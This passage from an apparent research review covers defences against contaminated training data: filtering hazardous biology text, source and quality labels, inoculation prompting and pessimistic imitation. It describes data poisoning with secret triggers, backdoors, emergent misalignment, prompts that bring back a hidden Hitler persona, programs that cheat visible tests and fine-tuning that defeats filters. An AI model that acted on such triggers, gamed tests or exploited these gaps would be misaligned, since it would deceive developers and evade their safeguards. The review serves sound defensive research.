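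Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove a related limit for reinforcement learning. Their adversary corrupts the agent's experience instead of its demonstrations. It watches every step and, in up to a fraction ε of episodes, can replace the reward and the next state with anything it likes. For any learning algorithm, there is an environment where the algorithm has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to find a policy within

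ε / ( 2(1 − γ) )

of the best one. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the best possible total is 1/(1 − γ), and the shortfall is ε/2 of that maximum.

The proof uses two environments chosen so that no single policy does well in both. The adversary can corrupt episodes in one to make it look like the other, so the learner can't tell which it is in, even with unlimited data. At ε = 1%, the shortfall is only half a percent of the maximum, but this is an average, and it could come from losing everything in one episode out of 200.

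Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Filtered Policy Gradient, that does not require the value of ε and tolerates corrupted rewards of any size. Its shortfall is guaranteed to be at most proportional to the fourth root of ε, which is about 0.32 when ε = 1%. This leaves a wide gap between the guarantee and the shortfall they prove unavoidable.

Outside information overcomes these limits. In the invented example, it would help to have a few episodes from writers the developers know to be careful, or to know which episodes came from the same person, since a later method groups data by source. When a filter is trained on labelled examples, the people who wrote the labels supply the outside information, so the filter can be no better than their judgement of what careful writers do.

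### Asking a careless expert again

Removing whole documents is wasteful when their writers are careless. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip and an episode has 1,000 steps, discarding every episode with a slip leaves about one episode in 23,000. Learning from all the recordings doesn't avoid the problem, because Sriraman and colleagues proved that the amount of data required grows exponentially.

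In a long calculation, for example, the learner has to know what to do at the last step after getting every earlier step right. If a single slip changes all the steps after it, hardly any recordings reach the last step correctly. The rest show what the expert does after a mistake, which is little use to a learner trying to copy someone who doesn't make mistakes.

Sriraman and colleagues therefore let the learner act and ask the noisy expert what to do in each situation it reaches. A learner that has got the first 99 steps right can then ask about the hundredth. The expert's answer is still noise with probability ε, but the expert's earlier mistakes no longer matter.

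Let H be the number of steps, N the number of policies the learner is choosing between, and d the shortfall in reward that the developers will accept. If the clean expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner knows ε and ν, the number of episodes required is roughly

- from recordings alone: ln N / ( d · (1 − ε)^(H+2) );
- with questions: H² · ln N / ( d² · (1 − ε)² ).

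With 1,000 steps and ε = 5%, the part of the first formula that depends on ε and H is about 2 × 10²², compared with about 1.1 million in the second. At ε = 1%, that part of the first formula falls to about 24,000, so recordings may well be good enough if slips are rare or episodes are short. Both formulas leave out constants and describe worst cases.

Learners seldom know ε and ν. Sriraman and colleagues point out that the clean expert may then be impossible to identify, as before. They avoid this problem by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic and that the noise never gives any action a probability above ρ. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − ε, and any wrong one with probability at most ερ, so the right action is the most common as long as ε(1 + ρ) is below 1. Typing errors spread over thousands of possible tokens easily meet this condition. A malicious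 writer who always chooses the same wrong action has ρ = 1. The condition then holds only if ε is below one half in every situation, including rare ones where most of the writers may be malicious.

In one experiment, a teacher trained small student models to add 31 numbers and find the remainder when the sum is divided by 7, writing out each intermediate step. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Students that queried the teacher about their own most likely answers learned the task perfectly. Students that learned from recordings, or that queried the teacher about answers sampled at random from their own probabilities, learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With a perfect teacher, most methods worked, and students learned fastest from recordings.

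The second experiment used school mathematics problems. A Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters taught one with 270 million, and the researchers made the teacher so random that its score fell from about 60% to 0%. Only one of the five methods, a version of asking about the student's most likely answers, achieved more than trivial accuracy. The student could still learn from a teacher that never got a full answer right because the teacher's individual steps contained useful information.

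This approach needs an expert who is available to answer, such as a robot operator, a hired demonstrator or a teacher model. It doesn't work for old web pages, whose anonymous authors can't be asked what to type next. It also doesn't help with malicious writers, who can give bad advice about the learner's situations as easily as about their own.

### Filtering out a subject

In the largest experiments, researchers have removed a subject from the training data and tested what the model knew afterwards. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first looked for words on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, over 90% of the total, passed without further checks. The researchers either discarded the rest or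 sent them to a trained classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

They tested the models on questions about related but harmless knowledge, excluding any that other models could answer without seeing the question. With the blocklist alone, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4% when the models could see four possible answers, and from 36.3% to 24.4% when they had to judge each answer separately. Guessing would give 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the score fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%, and adding the classifier in the last stage of training brought it back to 44.8%.

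Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall) with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. By the earlier formula, catching 98% adds 3.9 nats. But these figures come from scientific papers and web pages whose authors weren't trying to avoid a filter. Anyone trying to avoid it could get past the first stage by using fewer than two of the listed terms.

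The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well once they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, an additional kind of safety training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filter lowers the weight of unwanted material at the start of an episode, but it does not control what a user or a search tool adds later.

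Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless skills. By the same measure, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the advantage when the possible answers were visible, and all of it when they weren't.

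Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test scores can be misleading. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best was a large model that followed written instructions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But on real training data, using the large model to double-check what the small one flagged made the filter useless, and the dangerous knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data increased slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial test documents. A developer who estimates r on artificial examples may therefore be quite wrong about r on real data.

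### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only a few sentences cover the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the tokens about that subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The stronger version of their method replaces each medical token with a placeholder that the model isn't trained to predict.

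At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and lost little or nothing in other subjects.

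Even a small increase in classification errors made token filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford flipped some of their best classifier's decisions at random. That classifier already disagreed with their own labels on about 11% of tokens. Lowering the threshold, so that the filter removed more harmful and harmless tokens alike, made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it somewhat reduced general ability. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with model size could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

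To measure how much a few missed documents matter, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective at keeping the model from learning Spanish when even a few of the Spanish stories escaped the filter.

Their alternative keeps the labelled Spanish text in the training data but lets it change only a small, dedicated part of the network, which they erase after training. Spanish text without a label also tends to change mainly that part, because the network already handles Spanish there. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, but after the erasure the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The effect is like adding a second filter that catches 99.3% of what the first one missed, or another 5 nats. In a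 test on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%. The models had at most 254 million parameters, so the method may work differently at full scale.

### How soon later training undoes a filter

Developers almost always train a model further after the first stage, and the new data may teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. These models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times better than models that had only later safety training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge.

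Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report far less resistance to relearning in *DETER*. They removed medical text from the training data of a billion-parameter model, then counted how many tokens of medical research papers it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering, about the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering. In the Wikipedia test by Shilov and colleagues, a much smaller model needed 85 million tokens to recover from the removal of biology articles.

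The difference in tests probably explains much of the gap. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained specifically on research papers, so a little training on their style and vocabulary could quickly improve the filtered model's predictions. The Wikipedia test used the same kind of article that the unfiltered model had learned from, so the filtered model had to catch up on content as well. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions, which depend less on style. It is therefore hard to generalize from these figures about how long a filter lasts.

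Glarou and Jaggi also made the effect last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the original training data. A classifier's mistakes do more harm with this method, because the model becomes worse at predicting any good document that the classifier wrongly selects.

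### Knowledge and behaviour

These experiments all removed knowledge, whereas a contaminating policy is a way of behaving. A model can't recite the steps of a laboratory procedure it has never read about, but it can be rude or dishonest using words that appear in harmless documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering can build durable safeguards for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or for niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

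Removing bad behaviour from the data can backfire. Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* for keeping some toxic text, because a model that has seen enough of it represents toxicity more clearly, which makes the behaviour easier to remove in later training. O'Brien and colleagues recount that this study and another from the same year found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the argument holds for tendencies, which don't depend on precise facts, but not for knowledge that comes from a small number of documents.

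An experiment by Rathi and Radford supports this distinction. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more of the ordinary ones. They didn't need to know medicine to do this, apparently because a model can easily distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Toxic text can't be recognised this way, since most of its words also occur elsewhere. Document filtering worked less well, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

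Keeping some bad text in the training data of a mixed reference raises ε. If the model also learns to separate the bad writers more sharply from the good ones, a hostile prompt needs fewer sentences to make the model imitate the bad ones. But the same separation helps a developer who wants to detect the bad writers, or to label their text instead of removing it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives a different reason to filter less, finding that language models can do best with no quality filter. That result concerns how well models learn when data is scarce, though, and doesn't show that they can learn safely from malicious writers.

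Some skills also fall between knowledge and behaviour. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. Breaking into a system draws on the same understanding of software as writing and repairing it, so a model good at programming can probably work out much of what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering.

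Filtering out data that could teach an agent dishonesty may be harder still, because a filter that removed every villain and satirist a model could learn from would also remove a good deal of literature. Chen and colleagues propose a narrower filter that would remove research papers describing how an AI system could deceive people or exploit its reward, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They didn't test this filter in their experiment.

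### Traits that don't show in the text

Every filter described so far judges a document by its content, but documents can pass a trait to a model without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed this with a model that was given a preference for owls and then wrote lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The German habit that passed through lists of numbers in the dilution experiments is another example of this effect.

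A person or classifier would find nothing objectionable in such a list, so r is close to zero at any threshold that keeps ordinary lists. The effect appeared when the two models shared a starting point but not when they came from different base models. This suggests that the signal lies in small statistical patterns that only a closely related network learns. The effect is therefore unlikely to be useful to a stranger posting text on the web, unless that person can generate the text with a model closely related to the one under attack.

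The risk is greater for developers who train a new model on text written by an earlier version of it, as many do. If the earlier version had learned a bad behavior, filtering its output for bad content might not stop the new model from learning it too. Those developers would learn more from testing how the earlier model behaves than from reading what it wrote.

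## Labelling data by source or quality and conditioning on the label

Developers can keep suspect documents in the training data and label every document by its source or quality. They train the model on the text and labels together, then use the model with the trusted label in its context as the reference. In one experiment, labels cut the average toxicity of a model's writing by a factor of about 13. But the model can still imitate the bad writers, and a hostile prompt or a forged label can make it do so. Formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

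### The arithmetic of a label

Suppose that a fraction u of the bad documents and a fraction v of the good ones carry the trusted label. The contamination fraction among documents with that label is

ε_T = εu / ( εu + (1 − ε)v ).

With ε = 1%, u = 2% and v = 90%, this is about 0.02%. The label divides the odds of a bad writer by 45, which lowers the log-odds by ln 45, or 3.8 nats. Copying the bad writers from the start of an episode can then use up to 8.4 nats instead of 4.6, which is still within a budget of 10.

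A filter that discarded every document without the trusted label would leave the same 0.02%. If models reproduced their data exactly, filtering and conditioning on the label would give identical references. But real networks share what they learn across labels. A model that was never trained on fraudulent pages has to be shown how fraud works, whereas a model trained on the full labelled data has already seen those pages, and the label is only one clue it uses to infer who is writing.

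Later text can outweigh the label. If a bad writer is three times as likely as a trusted one to write each sentence of a prompt, each sentence adds 1.1 nats of evidence for a bad writer, so four sentences more than cancel the label. The bad writers' weight passes one half after five such sentences without the label and after eight with it. The label therefore makes an attack need a longer prompt but doesn't prevent it, as Wolf and colleagues proved for protective prompts. The calculation treats the label and the text as independent evidence, which is more reasonable when the label names a source than when a classifier inferred it from the text.

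In return, the model can be used to detect bad writing. With the same rates, 9% of the documents without the trusted label are bad, so a text that only bad writers produce is about 400 times more likely under the untrusted label than under the trusted one. An overseer could compare the two probabilities for anything an agent writes, which is much harder with a model that wasn't trained on the bad documents.

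### Good and bad markers

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. Prompted with the good marker, the trained model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. If we treat these scores as rates of bad behaviour, the marker reduced the rate by a factor of about 13, or 2.6 nats.

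They ran the same test on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted code. Filtering also worked well, and beat the markers on code formatting. But for personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the models' predictions were from those of a much larger model. The models with markers did about as well as ordinary models on most language tests, though they were worse at writing code that worked.

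Markers worked best when training included them from the start. A model that had them throughout training scored 0.0013 for personal information (lower is better), while one that had them only in fine-tuning, after half of the ordinary training, scored 0.0018.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output, building on its most successful attempts over ten rounds. Scores for bad output kept rising with no clear plateau, though on toxicity and personal information the models with markers scored up to ten times lower than ordinary ones after the last round. The rise fits the idea that a label provides a limited amount of evidence, but it doesn't show that labels are a weaker defence than filtering, because filtered models also got worse from round to round.

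Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents. The mixture account suggests this is because a document label provides evidence only once, while a sentence marker provides it again before every sentence. Suppose the history makes it 99% likely that the writer is bad, and half of a bad writer's sentences are harmful. With the error rates from the earlier example, the good marker lowers the chance that the next sentence is harmful from about 50% to 2%. Sentence markers don't help against a fraud in which each sentence looks harmless.

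A model that learns to predict markers can also write them. If the reference puts a bad marker before 5% of sentences, an agent can write one while adding about 3 nats to its KL divergence from the reference. After the marker, the reference gives bad text a higher probability, so the constraint penalises misbehaviour less. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of the experiments, explains that the researchers set the bad marker's probability to zero when generating text. Another solution is to never train the model to predict the markers.

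### Web addresses as labels

Labelling text by quality takes a classifier, but most web text already comes with a website name that can serve as a source label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put this name before the text of each page. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The last 10% of training left out the website names so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with the names throughout averaged 50.3% across ten tests when they were left out, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model.

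Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's web address made the model several times less likely to produce toxic output. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt started with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it started with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Each result comes from a single training run.

Training was just as efficient when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string. The benefit therefore comes from knowing which documents belong together rather than from what the address means. Grouping also helps developers tell whether harmful acts come from all writers or only a few, but they still have to know which group to trust.

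Models can partly learn which groups of documents are useful. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on data that was seven-eighths junk, which greatly reduced how much useful knowledge they stored. Putting one special symbol before the useful documents reversed much of this loss, even though nobody told the models what the symbol meant. With the symbol, models that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much as models trained without junk that saw each fact 100 times.

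Results for other kinds of label are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens labelled with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens in the ordinary way, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues found topic labels nearly as helpful as web addresses, possibly because their topics were more specific, such as "technology leader biography". These experiments measured how fast models learn, so a quality label that didn't help in them could still make a reference model safer, as the markers did.

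Labels can also make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose sentences depended on hidden properties. Models trained with labels inferred those properties less accurately from short prompts than models trained without labels, but about as accurately from longer ones. A reference model trained on labelled data might therefore need more unlabelled text to infer whether the writer is honest.

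### Learning which source to believe

Labels can affect which claims a model treats as true, as well as how it writes. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with a random alias in place of each name. Separate lines linked aliases to people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each line included one of two random strings. Lines with one string always agreed with the answers to the questions, and lines with the other never did.

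The researchers then trained the model on new aliases without any questions. It made more use of the new definitions that had the reliable string, although nothing in this second stage rewarded that. The difference was small, and the data was artificial. In one test the model did even better with a new third string, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Warning tags

Labels can also be added only to unsafe text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning tag at random points in passages that a classifier had judged unsafe, so that tags made up about 5% of their length, and left safe passages untagged. If a model matches the distribution of this data exactly, the probability it gives to the tag at any point is roughly 5% of the probability that the classifier would flag the passage. For example, a tag probability of 2.5% would mean a roughly even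 chance that the classifier would flag the passage.

Their method uses this reading during generation. It develops several continuations in parallel and drops those in which the tag is likely to come next, so what the model learned about bad text helps it avoid producing it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) objects that a tag can come before the unsafe words it is meant to mark, and that the tags are much less effective without this way of generating text. This dependence is a drawback for a distance limit, because the safer reference is then the model combined with its search procedure, and the probabilities of that combination are harder to calculate.

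Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used a tag to make refusals more precise. They further trained chat models on biology text with a special token before each hazardous sentence. In fine-tuning, they taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the token came just before the answer, and to refuse them otherwise. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct on hazardous questions | Correct on general and harmless biology questions |
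|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Refusals plus marked answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Training on refusals alone also made the model refuse many harmless questions. To test whether knowing the dangerous answers makes refusals more precise, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Across 24 runs, models that knew more about the hazardous subject tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. When the models had to write out their answers, the model trained with marked answers still refused 30% of harmless questions about viruses, compared with 48% for the one trained only on refusals.

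### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting labels bad data with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model still often answered in capitals but used English, because it had learned to speak Spanish only when instructed.

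The same idea also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment, and the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described the model's code as often having subtle flaws also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention flaws did not.

Bayes' rule suggests why this works. In the earlier example, 6,000 slightly suspicious answers raised the odds of a bad character by a factor of 10²⁶. With an instruction to be evil, a good character following orders would be about as likely to give those answers, so they are no longer much evidence of a bad character. An instruction that removes only half of the difference in log-likelihood still leaves a factor of 10¹³. Real training moves a model far less than this, but the calculation suggests that the instruction has to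 account for the behaviour almost completely.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried many instructions in four settings. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one setting, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions tried there, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

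The method doesn't require anyone to pick out the bad examples. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each containing a secret trigger, with 6,000 secure ones. Throughout training, they told the model that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This largely disabled the backdoor, even though the instruction didn't identify the trigger or the poisoned examples. Someone still had to suspect a backdoor, because instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. Wichers and colleagues list having to know the bad behaviour in advance as a limitation, and it is a serious one for data from untrusted sources.

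The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Kaczér and colleagues found that the method prevented emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model but was less effective in a 7-billion-parameter one. They also report that giving a model an evil trait during reinforcement learning can stop it from learning the task at all.

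### How the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the bad behaviour, and many prompts besides the original instruction can trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When answering in the format used in training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate to nearly zero in nine runs out of ten. But when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate was nearly 100%.

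Some related instructions, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had the same effect to a lesser degree. Results varied widely between runs. A second inoculation instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording. In the insecure-code experiment, inoculated models became misaligned when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the same prompt did not make the original model misaligned.

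Models can also learn labels that nobody intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model seemed almost perfectly safe on general questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples and had become a label for them.

The behaviour returns less often if the model wrote the training answers itself. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When the inoculation instruction was restored, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. The instruction had already made the model's own wrong answers likely, so training on them changed its general character less.

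*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts which bring the behaviour back put the model in internal states close to those of the training context. Similarity in internal states predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording, and it might help developers find dangerous prompts in advance.

Researchers have tried several ways to confine the behaviour to its label. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small share of clean examples under other prompts, so that the model learns when not to show the behaviour. This produced less leakage than ordinary inoculation in all 36 cases tested, which covered six settings and six kinds of prompt that shouldn't bring out the behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation instruction as a backdoor trigger and trains the model to give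 its normal answers even when the instruction is present.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with an invented token, which they remove before release so that users can't type it. This worked for cheating on tasks but failed for flattery and harassment. Their analysis indicates that the method leaves the behaviour in the model, hidden behind inputs that users can't reach. An invented token can also pick up a meaning that ordinary words express. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a similar "quarantine" token and found that English synonyms often brought out misaligned behaviour, as did prompts that negated the original instruction.

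### Who would write such a text?

A label can name a real source, such as an encyclopedia, or a judged quality, such as a high score from a classifier. It can also describe an author who doesn't exist, such as the most careful and honest security expert in the world. Developers can check a real source by reading what it published, and a quality score is as reliable as the person or classifier that assigns it. An imaginary author has no documents, so the model must infer what kind of author would write under that description.

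The guess can easily be wrong. Suppose that 0.1% of all pages are fraudulent, and that one in ten fraudulent pages calls itself "officially verified and completely safe", compared with one in 10,000 honest pages. About half of the pages with that phrase would then be fraudulent. A developer who put the phrase at the top of a prompt to get trustworthy text would raise the contamination fraction from 0.1% to about 50%.

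For harmless purposes, imaginary sources can help. Gao and colleagues invented web addresses to suit their test questions, such as factquizmaster.com, and the average score of a model trained with source labels rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. A model trained without the labels hardly benefited. Presumably the labelled training data included many real quiz sites with similar names, so the model could predict what such a site would publish.

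In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider much more ambitious requests, such as asking a powerful model to predict a plan for reducing the risks of AI. They point out that asking for more always means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk that the predicted text is unsafe. If the requested plan is better than any known person could write, a malign AI may be a more plausible author than a brilliant human. They therefore think the strategy is promising mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

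The same reasoning suggests that developers should ask for a kind of author who is common in the data. For example, "an experienced nurse answering a patient" describes thousands of real writers. The reference model is then less impressive, but the developers know much better whom it is imitating.

### Forged and mistaken labels

A label quickly loses its value when bad writers can obtain it. The table varies the fraction of bad documents that have the trusted label, with ε fixed at 1% and v at 90%.

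| Bad documents with the trusted label | Contamination given the label | Value of the label | Divergence needed to copy the bad writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.002% | 6.1 nats | 10.7 nats |
| 2% | 0.02% | 3.8 nats | 8.4 nats |
| 20% | 0.22% | 1.5 nats | 6.1 nats |
| 50% | 0.56% | 0.6 nats | 5.2 nats |
| 100% | 1.1% | −0.1 nats | 4.5 nats |

In the last row, conditioning on the label makes the result slightly worse, because every bad document has the label and a tenth of the good ones don't. If the label is a web address where anyone can post, a fraudster can get it without fooling a classifier. Carlini and colleagues' estimates for Wikipedia suggest that even a well-guarded source can be exploited this way.

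A source's good record can also make its false statements more harmful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that when 95% of the definitions marked with a string were true, their model relied more on the false ones than on true definitions marked with the unreliable string. An attacker who gets a few lies into a reliable source benefits from the true statements it has published.

As with filtering, overall rates can hide a problem in a particular context. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents containing a secret trigger, and five of them receive the trusted label. If no honest document contains the trigger, every trusted document containing it is poisoned, so the label gives no protection when the trigger appears. A filter would have left only those five, probably too few for the model to learn the backdoor. A model trained on all 250 documents with their labels can learn the backdoor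 from the other 245, and the five may be enough for it to connect the backdoor to the trusted label. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

Honest labelling mistakes have the same effect as forgeries, but labelling smaller units of text may reduce these mistakes. Rathi and Radford found classifiers that label single tokens generalise well even from poor training labels, while classifiers that label whole documents don't.

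People can also forge a label after training by putting it in a prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that read both images and text judge news partly by the outlet it seems to come from, and warns that someone could exploit this to make false content seem credible or to suppress true content. Anyone who supplies text to the model can forge a label made of ordinary words, such as a web address. To prevent this, developers can reserve a special token for the label and remove it from text that comes from users and web pages.

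When Lee and colleagues added the token that marks hazardous answers to the user's question, the model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions, compared with 86.3% without the token. In the fine-tuning that taught the model to give hazardous answers, the token always came just before the answer, where a user of an online service can't put it. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can put it there, but Lee and colleagues' claims don't cover that case.

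## Requiring agreement between separately trained models

A reference can assign each act the lowest probability that any of several models gives it, so one bad source can't make an act likely on its own. If the models learned from separate sources and at least one source is clean, an agent close to this reference is also close to the clean source, even if nobody knows which source is clean. The method requires models that often agree, and they may hardly agree on long texts. As before, formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

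### A pessimistic imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied this rule to competing hypotheses about a single demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues later proposed using the resulting imitator as the reference model for KL limits, to stop agents from exploiting unlikely hypotheses that an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't rule out.

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator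 to choose.

Suppose two hypotheses about an office worker remain. One gives "reply" a probability of 60% and "forward" 40%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator replies 60% of the time, forwards 10% of the time, and asks the worker the remaining 30% of the time.

If the true policy τ is among the kept hypotheses, the minimum ρ_min can't exceed it for any action. The proof that Cohen and colleagues give for KL limits therefore takes one line:

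ρ_min(y | h) ≤ τ(y | h), so KL(π‖ρ_min) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. An ordinary imitator averages its hypotheses, so a bad hypothesis makes bad acts more likely. The pessimistic imitator instead gives each act the lowest probability that any of its hypotheses assigns. An extra hypothesis can only lower these probabilities, so the imitator asks more questions but is no more dangerous.

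The true policy stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's starting weight. If w is one in a million, an α of 10⁻⁸ makes this probability at least 99%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become steadily rarer, although the requests may never stop.

The imitator was tested on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, and each run had roughly 12,000 requests. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. The theoretical limit on how often it asks is much weaker. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

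The guarantee also requires the true policy to be on the list, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. No practical version exists for language models. Cohen and colleagues think a set of several trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, because the set may leave out an important hypothesis.

### When the demonstrator is a crowd

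If many people supplied the data, the demonstrator in the theorem is the whole crowd. The true policy is then the mixture (1 − ε)τ + εν, and the guarantee becomes

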